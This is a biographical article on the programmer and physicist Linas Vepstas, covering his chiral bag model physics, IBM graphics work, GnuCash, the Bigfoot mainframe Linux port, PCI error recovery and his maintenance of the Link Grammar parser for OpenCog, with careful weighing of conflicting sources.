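# Linas Vepstas: a career from physics and Linux to OpenCog

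## Physics, computer graphics and a first start-up, 1980–1998

Linas Vepstas is a programmer who trained as a theoretical physicist. Since 2007 he has worked on OpenCog, an open-source project that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the range of tasks people can. Before that he designed 3D graphics systems at IBM, started three small companies, led development of the personal-finance program GnuCash and helped bring the Linux operating system to IBM's large computers. His Linux work included the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs, and a port, a version of existing software that runs on a different kind of machine. For long stretches he has also been a maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter a shared software project and publishes its releases.

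Nearly all the dates in this career come from two undated documents. One is a résumé on Vepstas's website, and the newest publications it lists are from October 2008. The other is *Dr. Linas Vepstas*, a biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological catastrophes. The Lifeboat Foundation quotes him and links to his own pages, so where the two accounts agree it may be repeating him. Its biography is also less precise than the résumé. Vepstas calls himself a founding member of the Gnome Foundation, which supports desktop software for Linux, while the Lifeboat Foundation calls him "the founder". Where the accounts conflict, the résumé is probably more reliable, though people write résumés to get hired.

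| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 1980 | BA in physics, University of Chicago |
| 1985 or 1986 | PhD in physics, State University of New York at Stony Brook |
| 1986–1987 | Research posts at Saclay, near Paris, and in Kraków |
| 1987 or 1988 to 1995 | 3D graphics architect at IBM |
| 1995–1998 | Founder of Teleport Travel, later Intransco |
| 1998–2007 | Contract work for IBM, the Linux kernel, GnuCash and two more start-ups |
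| From 2007 | Novamente (Ben Goertzel's AI company), the Link Grammar parser, and OpenCog with its AtomSpace database |
| 2011–2014 | Machine-learning work at Poulin Holdings and Aidyia |
| From 2014 | Hanson Robotics, alongside OpenCog |

The entries from 2011 on have only the Foundation behind them, and an undated page cannot establish that he is still at Hanson Robotics.

Vepstas dates his doctorate to 1986 and his start at IBM to 1988, while the Foundation puts each a year earlier. The later date fits better for IBM, because he dates Saclay to 1986–1987 and Kraków to 1987. A 1987 start is possible, but he would have had to leave Saclay, complete the Kraków post and join IBM in the same year. No similar evidence helps date the doctorate. He may have defended his thesis late in 1985 and received the degree in 1986, but that is a guess, and it would take Stony Brook's own record to settle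 it.

### The physics

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, his first paid programming job was with John Simpson, working on programs that analysed data from the charged-particle instruments aboard the Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11 spacecraft. The Foundation gives no year, and the employment list in his résumé starts only after his doctorate. Vepstas mentions minor studies in AI, child development and psychology, the one early hint of his work after 2007. His thesis was titled "Chiral Models of the Nucleon". A nucleon is a proton or a neutron, both of which are baryons, particles built from three quarks.

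A proton is hard to describe because the force between quarks, which is the subject of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), acts differently at different distances. Very close together, quarks move almost freely, and physicists can calculate their behavior. At about the size of a proton, quarks can't escape one another, and it is more manageable to describe them in terms of mesons, chiefly the light ones called pions. The chiral bag model uses quarks at short range and pions at long range. *The Chiral Bag*, a review by Brown and Rho (1988), explains how the two descriptions fit together.

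The bag is a sphere of radius R. It contains free quarks, which obey the Dirac equation, the standard equation for relativistic particles of their kind. Outside the bag there is only a pion field. In the arrangement that the physicist T. H. R. Skyrme studied, the field at each point has an internal direction that points straight away from the centre, like a hedgehog's spines, and an angle θ describes how far the field has turned there. Far from the centre, θ drops to zero. If there is no bag and θ equals π at the centre, the field wraps exactly once around the space of its possible values, and no smooth change can unwrap it. Skyrme proposed that this wrapped field, now called a Skyrmion, is the baryon, and that the number of wrappings is the baryon number, which is one for a proton.

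At the surface of the bag the quark field ψ has to satisfy

−i (n·γ) ψ = exp(iθ τ·n γ₅) ψ

where n is the outward direction, the γs are the matrices of the Dirac equation, the τs are matrices that mix up and down quarks, and θ is the pion angle at radius R. Set θ to zero and the right-hand side is just ψ, which is the plain wall of an older theory, the MIT bag model. The plain wall has a defect. A quark that bounces off it reverses its motion and keeps its spin, so a left-handed quark comes back right-handed. For massless quarks QCD has a symmetry, chiral symmetry, that does not allow this. In the chiral bag the pion field at the wall compensates for the flip. A further condition requires that the axial current, the flow that goes with chiral symmetry, be the same just inside the surface and just outside it. Quarks carry the current as far as the wall, and pions carry it on from there.

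Since no quark crosses the wall, one would expect the whole baryon number to stay inside, and it does not. In quantum theory even an empty bag has a "sea" of filled negative-energy states, and the wall shifts the energies of all of them. Martin and Stavenga (2011), in *Non-perturbative proton stability*, explain the bookkeeping: each filled state counts as plus one half and each empty state as minus one half, so the baryon number of the sea is minus half the sum of the signs of all the energies. The sum is infinite, and physicists tame it by fading out the very high energies. When θ is zero, positive and negative levels balance. At most other angles they do not, and an empty spherical bag ends up with baryon number

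−(1/π)(θ − ½ sin 2θ).

Goldstone and Jaffe (1983), in *Baryon number in chiral bag models*, derived the general formula, with the opposite sign convention, for bags of any shape. With the proton's three quarks included, the baryon number inside the bag is 1 − (1/π)(θ − ½ sin 2θ). The bag replaces the core of the pion field, so the field outside wraps only partially and contributes the remaining (1/π)(θ − ½ sin 2θ). The total is therefore one for any R, and physicists call this independence from the wall's position the Cheshire Cat principle. In a very small bag, θ is close to π and the pion field carries nearly all the baryon number, but θ becomes small in a large bag and the quarks carry nearly all of it. At θ = π/2 each carries half, a case that Rho, A. S. Goldhaber and Brown noticed before anyone had the general formula.

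Vepstas, Jackson and Goldhaber (1984) turned to the bag's energy, which is harder to calculate than its baryon number, in *Two-phase models of baryons and the chiral Casimir effect*, published in *Physics Letters B*. The Casimir effect is the change that walls make to the energy of empty space. The three calculated what the sea of quarks contributes to the bag's energy and axial current, and found logarithmic infinities in both contributions. To remove them, they required the axial current to stay finite as the bag shrinks to nothing and θ goes to π. With that subtraction, the quark region joins smoothly onto the pion region, and only a pure Skyrmion remains when R reaches zero.

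Brown and Rho describe a 1985 paper by Zahed, Wirzba and Meissner, who found a worse, linear infinity in the axial current and concluded that the model was unsound. Brown and Rho disagreed, arguing that the chiral bag is only an effective theory and that the linear term vanishes when θ is 0, π/2 or π. One could then trust the model only at those three angles, or find a subtraction that varies smoothly between them. They credit the second approach to Vepstas, Jackson and Goldhaber, but concede that it leaves some freedom in the finite remainder, an error of perhaps ten per cent. They also thank Vepstas for a comment on the possibility that the linear infinity was an artefact of how people had cut off the sum.

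In a 1985 Stony Brook preprint, the same three authors followed up by studying how baryon number is spread out in space. Brown and Rho report that the measures of this spread are finite. For reasonable parameters, the resulting radius hardly depends on R, as long as the coefficient of Skyrme's stabilising term stays constant while θ is above π/2.

This is good evidence that Vepstas did real work on a problem physicists were actively studying, but weaker evidence of how the wider field received it, because he was working among people already interested in the model. Brown was at Stony Brook University, where Vepstas took his doctorate, and Rho was at the Saclay laboratory, where Vepstas had his first research post. A group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, where he went next, had calculated much the same radius in 1985.

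Physicists still use it. Martin and Stavenga used it to estimate how fast protons might decay, since a Skyrmion with a hole in it can slowly unwind through the hole. Their estimate of the unwinding rate fell by roughly a factor of ten when they included the Casimir energy of the quarks inside, the quantity Vepstas and his colleagues had worked on in 1984. In *Baryon Construction with η′ Meson Field*, Lin and Ma (2025) work through the same division of baryon number, then add a heavier meson, the η′, at the surface. This lets the quarks' colour charge leak out of the bag unless a further surface term cancels the leak.

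Vepstas later turned to mathematics. His résumé lists papers on number theory and numerical methods, including a 2008 article on differences of zeta values with the French mathematician Philippe Flajolet. He claims to have created or greatly expanded over 400 mathematics articles on Wikipedia. On his user page at the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he claims "many hundreds" of significant improvements and says he now edits Wikipedia infrequently.

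### Graphics at IBM

At IBM, Vepstas was an advisory programmer and an architect of 3D graphics systems. He describes his job as overseeing hardware and software development and coordinating with the business side. The systems used OpenGL, a standard set of commands that programs use to draw with graphics hardware. He lists himself as a founding member, in 1993, of the OpenGL Architecture Review Board, the committee in charge of the standard. He presumably represented IBM.

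His best-documented work from these years is the GLE Tubing and Extrusion Library, a set of routines in the C programming language. According to the *GLE Tubing and Extrusion Fact Sheet* on his website, the programmer supplies a flat outline and a path through space, and the library sweeps the outline along the path. A circle swept along a straight line makes a cylinder, and a circle swept around another circle makes a doughnut. At each point of the path, the programmer can also supply a two-by-three matrix that alters the outline before the library draws the next segment. Shrinking the circle step by step turns the cylinder into a cone. Rotating the outline as it advances gives the twisted shape of a drill bit, and sliding it sideways gives a shear. The library calculates the triangles that make up the surface and the directions the hardware needs for lighting, and OpenGL draws the result.

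He also claims that GLE outperforms every other implementation, most of them "by orders of magnitude", but gives no measurements there. According to the version history, he wrote the library in 1991 for two older graphics interfaces from IBM and Silicon Graphics, and converted it to OpenGL during 1993. His résumé dates the whole project to 1994, which is too late according to that history. He moved the code to GitHub in 2017, and the Linux distribution Debian carries manual pages for it that list Vepstas as the author.

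Vepstas is a co-inventor on two IBM patents in graphics hardware. *Method and apparatus for providing multi-command support in a rendering adapter* (Cook and Vepstas, 1996) describes a way for one graphics card to accept commands in more than one format. Their method extends the card's existing internal program and has the driver software on the computer share the work of interpretation. The obvious alternative would be to build a separate interpreter into the card for each format. They filed in April 1995, but the idea was older. What looks like the European version, *Multiple command set support for rendering components* (1993), has a priority date of July 1991.

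*Logical partitioning of gamma ramp frame buffer for overlay or animation* (Vanover, Vepstas and Wilkinson, 1997) describes a method for dividing the memory that stores the colour of every point on the screen. This memory is like a stack of layers, each holding one bit per point. The method splits the stack into groups, so that a program can redraw one object in its own group without changing the rest of the picture.

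Vepstas also mentions patents in processor design. The aggregator Patent Leaderboard lists four US patents on its page *Linas Vepstas*, but none of their titles is about processors. The two later patents concern computer security and predicting psychological groups from text.

### Teleport Travel

In 1995 Vepstas left IBM and, with venture capital, founded Teleport Travel, later Intransco, to sell air travel over the web. The exact date of the move is slightly uncertain. The Lifeboat Foundation says the service went live in June 1995, but *GLE Tubing and Extrusion Library* (Vepstas, 1996), a catalogue entry for the software, still lists an IBM address in Austin as his contact. He had most likely not updated an old form. The entry is dated 12 January 1996 but describes version 2.2.4, which his own version history places in March of that year, so neither date is reliable.

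In his résumé he calls Teleport the "first-ever web-based air travel reservation system". The Foundation goes further, calling it the first company to offer both reservations and ticket sales on the web. One site could have been first to take reservations and another first to sell tickets. The term "web-based" also excludes booking services that customers reached over other computer networks.

The claim may be true, but only these two accounts support it, and the Foundation's probably comes from Vepstas. Neither account names a competitor or cites a press report or a customer from 1995. The claim would be false if even one competitor was taking bookings on the web that May. Until someone compares Teleport's launch date with those of its competitors, it is safest to describe Teleport as an early web booking service whose founder believes it was the first.

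Vepstas says he left the company in 1998. The Foundation says it was sold in 1999 to "FAO Schwartz", presumably the toy retailer FAO Schwarz, but gives no price or reason. A toy retailer would be an unexpected buyer for an airline booking site. Vepstas had returned to IBM as a contractor in January 1998. He measured the performance of a web banking service that IBM ran with Integrion, and used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to model how the system behaved under load.

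## Linux on IBM machines and GnuCash, 1997–2007

In the same years that IBM paid Vepstas for the banking work, he did two larger projects without pay: a personal-finance program and a port of Linux to IBM's mainframes, the very large computers that banks and airlines rely on. Both were free software, which anyone may read, change and pass on.

### X-Accountant becomes GnuCash

Robin Clark, a student, began writing X-Accountant (xacc) in June 1997. He explained on the program's page that he was tired of restarting his computer in MacOS to run Quicken, a commercial finance program. Vepstas recalled in *I'll volunteer to help* (2003) that he joined in September 1997, when version 0.9 was nearly ready. That December, Clark wrote on the page that Vepstas had been keeping the project going, adding features and fixing bugs, while Clark was busy with schoolwork.

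The credits in GnuCash's *Lead Developers* list what Vepstas changed. He rewrote the internals to add double-entry bookkeeping, arranged the accounts in a hierarchy, added support for stocks and moved the handling of transactions into a separate "engine". GnuCash's *Project and Design Documentation* defines a transaction in the engine as a set of "splits". Each split is an amount in one account, and the values of all the splits in a transaction must sum to zero. Suppose someone pays a supermarket $100 from a checking account, $70 for food and $30 for cleaning supplies:

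| Account | Amount |
|---|---|
| Checking account | −100 |
| Food | +70 |
| Household supplies | +30 |
| Sum | 0 |

A simple checkbook program stores only the first line, perhaps with a label. With double entry, if the user types 60 instead of 70, the sum comes to −10 and the program can detect the error. A transfer between two accounts is also a single transaction that appears in both, so the user enters it only once. The method can't catch a purchase entered under the wrong heading, because the transaction still sums to zero.

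The engine stores accounts and transactions and has no code for windows or buttons. Almost at once, the developers wanted to replace Motif, the toolkit Clark had used for the interface, with the Gnome desktop's toolkit. They could write the new interface on top of the same accounting code. For versions 1.1 and 1.2, Vepstas also redesigned the register, the on-screen checkbook, so that most of it no longer depended on Motif. The separation also helped GnuCash support storage in either a file or a Postgres database, and Vepstas wrote the code that ran GnuCash's searches on Postgres.

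Vepstas was one of many contributors. Jeremy Collins got the first Gnome interface working, ran the website and held a popular vote on the program's new name. Rob Browning built the system for compiling the program and rewrote the reports in the Scheme language. Bill Gribble wrote the code for importing Quicken files, searching transactions, printing checks and handling currencies. Robert Merkel and Christian Stimming did much of the work on reports, James LewisMoss worked on file storage and automated tests, and Joshua Sled worked on scheduled transactions. None of Clark's original code was left by then, though almost every file still carried his name.

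X-Accountant became GnuCash in April 1998 according to Clark's page, and in August according to Vepstas. Both may be right, since Clark noted in April that GnuCash had no stable version yet, and Vepstas was referring to the release in which xacc 1.1.1 became gnucash 1.1.1.

How long Vepstas led the project is less clear. His résumé lists him as lead developer from 1997 to 2002, but in December 1997 Clark still described him as helping out. GnuCash's credits, published while Vepstas was running a company to support the program, list Dave Peticolas as gatekeeper of the source code, so by mid-2001 at the latest Vepstas no longer decided which patches went in. He most likely led development from early 1998 and handed over day-to-day control well before 2002.

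### Bigfoot

Vepstas started porting Linux to the System/390 mainframe in August 1998, after Daniel Lepore urged him to. He describes the project in *Linux on the IBM ESA/390 Mainframe Architecture* (Vepstas, 2000). He and a few other volunteers worked on the port, called Bigfoot. It was not an IBM project, although Vepstas was working for IBM on a contract at the time. Neale Ferguson, Peter Schulte-Stracke and Rob van der Heij contributed code and fixed bugs, Rick Troth helped with the boot loader, and Melinda Varian gave them access to the mainframes at Princeton University.

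He did not expect to make money from it. *How Linux came to the mainframe* (Joseph, 2019) reproduces his list of reasons, which puts "Stunt", "To learn" and "Because it's there" before any practical benefit. In Salon's *How Big Blue fell for Linux*, he calls the 390 a legendary design and says it was high time he learned it.

Most of the Linux kernel is in the C language, which is not tied to any one kind of processor. To get it running on a new machine, the volunteers needed four things:

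1. A compiler, to translate C into the mainframe's own instructions. Salon has Vepstas writing his own, but he did not start from nothing. David Pitts had been maintaining a version of the free compiler GCC for MVS, one of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and Bigfoot's compiler included many of Pitts's changes.
2. An assembler, to turn the compiler's output into binary machine code.
3. The hardware-specific part of the kernel, which starts the machine, manages memory, switches between programs and communicates with devices.
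4. A C library, the standard routines through which ordinary programs ask the kernel for services. They ported the GNU library, glibc.

Mainframes also do some things in ways that don't suit Linux. For example, a mainframe terminal handles text a line at a time, while Linux editors and command prompts need each keystroke as the user types it. In *Bigfoot i370 kernel*, Vepstas (2024) sees no way to build one kind of terminal on top of the other. A usable command line would need either a new type of terminal or a network connection, and Bigfoot had no network driver.

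By late 1999 the kernel would usually boot. Linux Journal's *The Penguin and the Dinosaur* reports that it could also load a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, and describes the port as "quite close to running". But without disk drivers it could not store files permanently, so nobody could have used it for real work.

Vepstas has given inconsistent dates for the port. In 2024 he dated it to February–December 1999, not August 1998. Perhaps the volunteers spent the first months on the compiler and assembler and turned to the kernel in February. The later dates could also be those of the surviving source files.

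#### IBM's own port

On 16 December 1999 Alan Cox, who maintained the stable version of the kernel, emailed Vepstas about a Linux port for the System/390. A team at IBM's laboratory in Böblingen, Germany, had delivered it with its own compiler, assembler and C library. Vepstas had heard rumours of the project but nothing definite. Two days later, after IBM's public announcement, he wrote to the Linux/390 mailing list that he had given the work many unpaid evenings and weekends and took IBM's actions as "a personal affront". He also argued that two teams had done the same work because one of them was secret, and that they could have got further together.

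Boas Betzler, who led the IBM team, told Salon that his engineers were "just a group of techies" who wanted to find out how smart they were. He said they meant to show what a mainframe could do and then hand the result to people who knew Linux. More senior engineers protected the project from rival groups inside IBM or hid it from them. By the time Salon published its article, IBM executives were presenting the port as part of a strategy, but the magazine concluded that it owed a lot to luck and office politics.

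Vepstas has explained the secrecy in different ways. In April 2000 he thought the Germans probably didn't know how open-source projects normally work, and he said they had feared reprisals from other parts of IBM. He added that people at IBM had tried to get some Bigfoot developers fired, but he named no one and gave no evidence. A few months later he told Salon that the team had been "stepping on all sorts of land mines internally". Salon took this as an acknowledgement that IBM's politics had made it impossible for the team to work in the open. In 2024 he was less forgiving, writing that IBM had "spurned and excluded" him and that its chief executive, Lou Gerstner, had decided to take control of Linux on the mainframe once Bigfoot became viable.

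Adam Thornton, who ran a Linux/390 site at Princeton, remembers it much the same way. In a 2021 message that Levine (2021) quotes, he says that IBM ignored Bigfoot until it came "alarmingly close to booting", and then an IBM port suddenly appeared. Bigfoot can't be the reason IBM began its port, because Salon dates the start of Betzler's work to the spring of 1998, some months before Vepstas began. It could plausibly have affected when IBM released the code, but neither Vepstas nor Thornton cites anyone at IBM who says so.

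Bigfoot did not survive competition from IBM's port, which had full-time staff and which Cox was already adding to the official kernel. Vepstas objected that IBM's version ran only on the newest mainframes, whereas Bigfoot also supported older ones. He also objected that IBM had supplied the driver for its network adapter without source code, which he considered a clear violation of the kernel's licence. He conceded that IBM's port was technically more advanced. According to Linux Journal, David Boyes soon used it in a test that started 41,400 copies of Linux on one medium-sized mainframe before the machine ran out of resources.

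Almost 25 years later, people who still write software for the old instruction set began asking for Bigfoot's code. Vepstas posted his working files in June 2024 and fixed three serious bugs in the assembler that August. In September he released a version that boots on Hercules, a program that imitates a mainframe on an ordinary computer. This version starts a shell and runs BusyBox, a compact set of standard Unix tools. He calls it "fully functional", but according to his own list of unfinished work, it still has no disk or network drivers and can use only one processor.

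### Gnumatic

Vepstas had been working on GnuCash for almost three years when Salon, eight months after IBM's announcement, described it as his new project. By then he had also founded a company, Gnumatic, to develop and support it. This was in January 2000, according to his résumé, or in February, according to Bill Gribble, who joined the company around March.

Gribble (2001), in *Robert Merkel answers questions on /. but leaves me with 1*, describes how Gnumatic failed. The company was a partnership between Vepstas and an investor, Linux Global Partners. From late 2000 it was short of cash because the investor had not paid all the money it had promised, and the staff worked for a long time without pay. Gribble raised enough money privately to make an offer for Gnumatic and set up a company, Linux Developers Group, to buy it, but Linux Global Partners wasn't interested. In May 2001 Gribble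 left to run the new company, and the other developers went with him. Vepstas stayed on as chief executive and only employee.

Vepstas (2001) replied in the same thread less than an hour and a half later and disputed very little of this. He wrote that the terms of the offer "were not realistic" and that Gnumatic was struggling to survive. He was trying to turn it into a general contractor for software, with a pool of 40 subcontractors. He quoted Gribble's paragraph about the missing money and unpaid staff without disputing it, so the two men probably agreed on those points. The investor's account is missing. An earlier statement on Slashdot blamed the collapse of the technology boom, but it is not an independent check because Gribble says he wrote it himself.

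According to his résumé, Vepstas left Gnumatic in July 2001. GnuCash survived because its licence let anyone continue the work. Gribble promised that his employees would work on it indefinitely, but Vepstas wrote in *Funding GnuCash Development* (2003) that it had no full-time paid developers by August of that year. He thought someone could make a living by selling support to small businesses, but said he'd had his "fill of small, struggling businesses for a while".

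Vepstas also says he became a founding member of the GNOME Foundation in 2000. That July, Gribble (2000) joined the discussions about setting up the Foundation, introducing himself in *gnucash/gnumatic introduction* as Gnumatic's representative. Vepstas could still have been one of the first individual members, but he is very unlikely to have been "the founder", as the Lifeboat Foundation calls him, because Gribble was answering an open invitation to talks already under way.

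### The Query Object Framework

In June 2003 Vepstas published the non-accounting parts of GnuCash's engine as a separate library, the Query Object Framework (QOF), because he wanted to use them in GnoTime, his time-tracking program. QOF lets a program search its own data by several conditions at once, such as every payment in May above $100, without a database or SQL, the usual database query language. Vepstas thought this was unique (*ANNOUNCE*, 2003).

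Vepstas was careful to say that others had written most of the code. Derek Atkins wrote the queries, Browning the storage of extra data under named keys, Gribble the exact arithmetic, and Peticolas the unique identifiers and the system for announcing changes. Vepstas himself contributed the connection to storage and the "books" and "sessions" that group a user's data.

Vepstas intended to keep the QOF library and GnuCash in sync by hand, and had no long-term plan. By October 2005 Neil Williams was announcing the library's releases. In *QOF 0.6.0 released!*, Williams (2005) expected the next major version of GnuCash to use the library as an external component. A few months later the GnuCash developers were arguing over which copy was authoritative. Chris Shoemaker objected that nobody had agreed to stop work on the copy inside GnuCash. Benoit Grégoire (2006) answered that there had never been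 a definite plan, but that nobody had opposed the move when Vepstas made it.

GnuCash still uses the framework, but as part of its own source code rather than as Vepstas's separate library. In June 2026 Lam (2026), in *gnucash stable*, was still revising files with names such as qofbook and qofquery in the program's engine. The query code in a recent version carries a 2002 copyright notice from Atkins (2002), in *qofquery.cpp*, dated a year before Vepstas's library.

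### Recovering from hardware errors

After Gnumatic, Vepstas helped run another start-up, Tristel International/TQI Corporation, as founder and vice president of technology from December 2001 to March 2003. He worked there on measurement electronics for the oil industry and GPS receivers for military aircraft. He then returned to IBM as a contractor, through a firm called EML, and worked on the Linux kernel for IBM's PowerPC servers until November 2007. His main project was PCI error recovery, and he also maintained a network driver called spidernet.

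PCI is a standard way of connecting cards, such as network adapters and disk controllers, to a computer. On most machines of the time, a serious PCI error halted the processor, and ignoring the error could corrupt data. IBM's servers had controller chips that could cut off one faulty card and leave everything else running. *PCI Bus EEH Error Recovery* (Vepstas, 2005) describes how the system then recovers.

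When the chip detects garbled data, or a card trying to write to memory the system has not assigned to it, it isolates that card's slot. It then blocks all writes to and from the card, and every read returns a number whose bits are all ones, as if the slot were empty. Because this can also be a legitimate value, the kernel queries the firmware, the server's built-in software, whenever it reads all ones to check whether the slot is isolated. Vepstas found that most of these errors came from badly seated cards or from bugs, often in drivers, the programs that let the kernel operate each device. Isolation had helped developers find and fix a number of driver bugs that would otherwise have silently corrupted memory.

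At first, Linux recovered by treating the card as if it had been unplugged and put back. It shut down the driver, waited five seconds, reset the card and restarted the driver. This required no changes to drivers, and for a network card it usually caused only an interruption. The result was much worse for a disk controller, because the system can't safely detach a disk until it has written out any data for it still in memory. It can't do that when the chip has cut off the card. If the disk held the operating system, "all is lost", Vepstas wrote, unless the administrator had kept the essential files in memory.

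The solution was to involve the driver, which could hold back its requests while the card restarted, so that the file system saw only a delay. In the interface that Vepstas (2005), in *PATCH: PCI Error Recovery*, describes, each driver supplies up to five functions, known as callbacks, for the kernel to call:

1. **error_detected**: the driver stops using the card and reports whether it can recover as things are, needs a reset, or has to give up.
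2. **mmio_enabled**: if every affected driver thinks it can recover, the kernel lets them communicate with their cards again to diagnose the problem, but the cards still may not access memory on their own.
3. **link_reset**: on the newer PCI Express standard, resetting just the connection sometimes clears the fault, and the driver then checks whether the card works.
4. **slot_reset**: if any driver asked for a full reset, the system resets the card electrically or switches its power off and on, and the driver sets it up from scratch.
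5. **resume**: once all the drivers report success, normal work starts again.

IBM's servers did not yet use the second and third callbacks, so they went from the error to the full reset and then resumed. As a safeguard, if a driver failed to detect the problem and tried to use a frozen card more than 10,000 times, the kernel treated the driver as stuck in an endless loop and halted the whole system.

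Vepstas shared the design of this interface with Benjamin Herrenschmidt, another kernel developer, and may not have been its main designer. Herrenschmidt had set out the scheme in an email around 5 April 2005. In a message that Brian King (2005) quotes, Vepstas calls his documentation a "cut-n-paste-modified copy" of that email, with a few new names and notes on IBM's servers. His larger contribution was getting the interface to work. The patch he sent with that message covered two drivers for SCSI disk controllers, ipr and sym53c8xx_2, and King replied on 1 June that it did not apply to the current kernel. On 22 June Vepstas posted another patch, which included two Intel network drivers, e100 and e1000, and said he had tested it only lightly. Six days later, in *PCI Error Recovery Overview* (2005), he split the work into 13 smaller patches and added a third network driver, ixgb.

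Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, committed Vepstas's 2005 documentation patch, *PCI Error Recovery*, in January 2006. The document is still in the documentation for kernel 6.19, from early 2026, and traces the design to the April 2005 discussions with Herrenschmidt. Drivers still opt in by supplying a set of callbacks. Vepstas's contract with IBM ended in November 2007, the month he began consulting for Novamente.

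## Joining Goertzel's circle and maintaining Link Grammar

Vepstas began consulting for Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, two months before the first release of OpenCog in January 2008. Goertzel had started OpenCog from Novamente's code. Vepstas describes his work at Novamente as research and programming in natural language processing. The Lifeboat Foundation says he was a senior researcher there until 2009 and worked on extracting systems of concepts from text, identifying what pronouns refer to, and determining which meaning of a word the writer intended (word-sense disambiguation). It also says he began consulting for Cerego, in Japan, in 2007, but Cerego isn't on his résumé.

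Neither Vepstas nor the Foundation explains how he met Goertzel, but one citation hints that they knew each other earlier. Their 2014 paper, *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus*, cites a web page on the program RelEx by Mike Ross, Vepstas and Goertzel, and dates it 2005. That is more likely the year work on RelEx began than the year the page was written, because the page is on OpenCog's wiki and OpenCog had no release until 2008.

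RelEx took the output of Link Grammar, a parser that works out the grammar of a sentence, and turned it into relations such as subject and object. From "Ben ate a cookie" it would extract that Ben is the subject of "ate" and the cookie is its object. Vepstas says he became maintainer of both programs in 2007.

Open Hub, a directory of open-source software, preserves the openings of some OpenCog blog posts from around the spring of 2008. In one, the writer has spent a day working out how to represent RelEx's output inside OpenCog, so that words could be disambiguated with WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The writer felt they were "just barely scratching the surface". Another post describes a weekend spent importing WordNet. Both are unsigned, but Vepstas probably wrote them, since this was his subject. A third post names him among the people removing "crufty and embarrassing bits"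 from OpenCog's code.

### How Link Grammar works

Sleator and Temperley introduced the theory of link grammar at Carnegie Mellon University in *Parsing English with a Link Grammar* (1991). OpenCog also credits John Lafferty, who worked with them on a probabilistic version. Sleator and Temperley published a shorter paper with the same title in 1993, by which time Temperley was in Columbia University's music department.

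Link Grammar doesn't divide a sentence into phrases. It joins pairs of words with typed links, and a dictionary specifies which links each word needs. An entry consists of connectors, each with a type and a direction: D+ needs a D- on some word to its right, and the two together make a D link. The sign "&" means that the word needs both connectors, and "or" means exactly one of them. A disjunct is one complete set of links that a word can take part in at once, so an entry with an "or" in it has several. Three of Sleator and Temperley's entries are enough to parse "the cat ran":

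| Word | Entry | Disjuncts |
|---|---|---|
| the | D+ | D+ |
| cat | D- & (O- or S+) | D- with O-, or D- with S+ |
| ran | S- | S- |

D links a determiner to its noun, S a subject to its verb, and O a verb to its object. The parser has to choose one disjunct for each word so that every connector finds a partner. If "cat" were an object, it would need a verb with an O+ somewhere to its left, and there isn't one. That leaves D- with S+, and everything fits:

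```
 +--D--+--S--+
 |     |     |
the   cat   ran
```

"Cat ran" fails because the D- on "cat" has no partner. "Ran the cat" fails because "ran" looks for its subject on the left.

The links in a sentence must also connect all the words, and they must not cross when drawn above the words. Most sentences meet the second requirement, but "The dog chased and bit Mary" is a problem because "dog" should link to "bit" and "chased" should link to "Mary", and those links cross. Sleator and Temperley added a special mechanism for conjunctions to handle such sentences.

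A real dictionary allows far more combinations than this one. In their 1993 dictionary, "cat" had 369 possible uses and "time" had 1,689, so a sentence can have many valid parses. The current parser ranks them by cost. OpenCog's *An Introduction to the Link Grammar Parser* describes a cost as roughly minus the logarithm of the probability of a connector or disjunct. The parser adds up the costs in each parse and prints the parse with the lowest total first. If two parses have the same total, it prefers the one with shorter links. For English, it normally ignores any connector with a cost of 2.9 or more.

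Vepstas thought disjuncts could also help distinguish word senses. "The bell chimed" and "he chimed in" both use "chime" as a verb, but in the second it has an extra connector for "in", which suggests a different meaning. *Linas' collection of NLP data* (Vepstas, 2008) describes how he tagged text with likely WordNet senses, using a method by the computer scientist Rada Mihalcea, and then compiled statistics on which senses went with which links. The parser could then suggest a sense from the grammar alone.

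The feature was experimental and optional. According to Debian's *README* for version 4.7.4, the labels were "not terribly accurate", and "to be" was particularly hard to label. One likely reason is that a program had chosen the original tags, so its mistakes went into the statistics.

### Maintaining the parser

The Free Software Foundation's *Link Grammar* entry lists two maintainers besides Vepstas, Dom Lachowicz and Amir Plivatsky. Lachowicz helped develop the word processor AbiWord, whose website hosted the parser for years.

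By February 2011 Vepstas had replaced Sleator and Temperley's mechanism for conjunctions with ordinary dictionary rules. Vepstas (2011) says in *Long, complex, but grammatically correct sentence* that this made the parser significantly faster. The change also left RelEx out of date, because RelEx still expected the old kind of link. The Lifeboat Foundation says he stopped leading RelEx that year.

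Plivatsky made most of the later gains in speed. Vepstas credited him with more than doubling the parser's speed in version 5.6.1 alone. Boubekki (2019), in *Parsing Based on Link-Grammars and SAT Solvers*, an unpublished draft paper, asked about the project's alternative parser, which used a general-purpose logic solver. Vepstas compared the two parsers, found the alternative at least twice as slow on one text and at least ten times as slow on another, and suggested removing it. OpenCog's *Link Grammar* puts the total improvement in speed since the Carnegie Mellon version at "more than an order of magnitude", or over tenfold.

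Other people wrote most of the dictionaries for new languages. Sergey Protasov's Russian dictionaries joined the main release in March 2013, and Jon Dehdari's Persian and Arabic ones in April 2014. Prachya Boonkwan's Thai dictionary, which has more than 100,000 words, first appeared in March 2022. The other new languages are much less developed. The German dictionary has 850 words, and in the Hebrew, Kazakh and Turkish prototypes "almost nothing works correctly (yet)".

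The latest release OpenCog lists is 5.13.0, from 28 October 2025. It was the fifth in about two months, after a gap of more than a year.

### The comparison with categorial grammar

In July 2022 a question on OpenCog's chat channel led Vepstas to write a short paper about another theory of grammar, combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). CCG gives each word a type that shows what it combines with. "Chased" has the type (S\NP)/NP, which means it takes a noun phrase on its right, then one on its left, to form a sentence. In Link Grammar the same verb is S- & O+. *Combinatory Categorial Grammar and Link Grammar are Equivalent* (Vepstas, 2022) translates each of CCG's rules for combining types into a way of joining or separating connectors.

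In that version he also thought he had found errors in Wikipedia's CCG derivation of "the dog bit John". The derivation is standard, and the error was in his translation, which made the noun phrase "the dog" link to its left, although the verb is on its right. Two days after announcing the paper, he posted a corrected version, *Combinatory Categorial Grammar is equivalent to Link Grammar* (Vepstas, 2022), and said the first had contained errors.

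Goertzel replied that the correspondence had always been "conceptually clear" but that no one had worked it out in detail before. Sleator and Temperley had already worked out part of it in 1993, when they showed how to convert a categorial grammar into a link grammar automatically.

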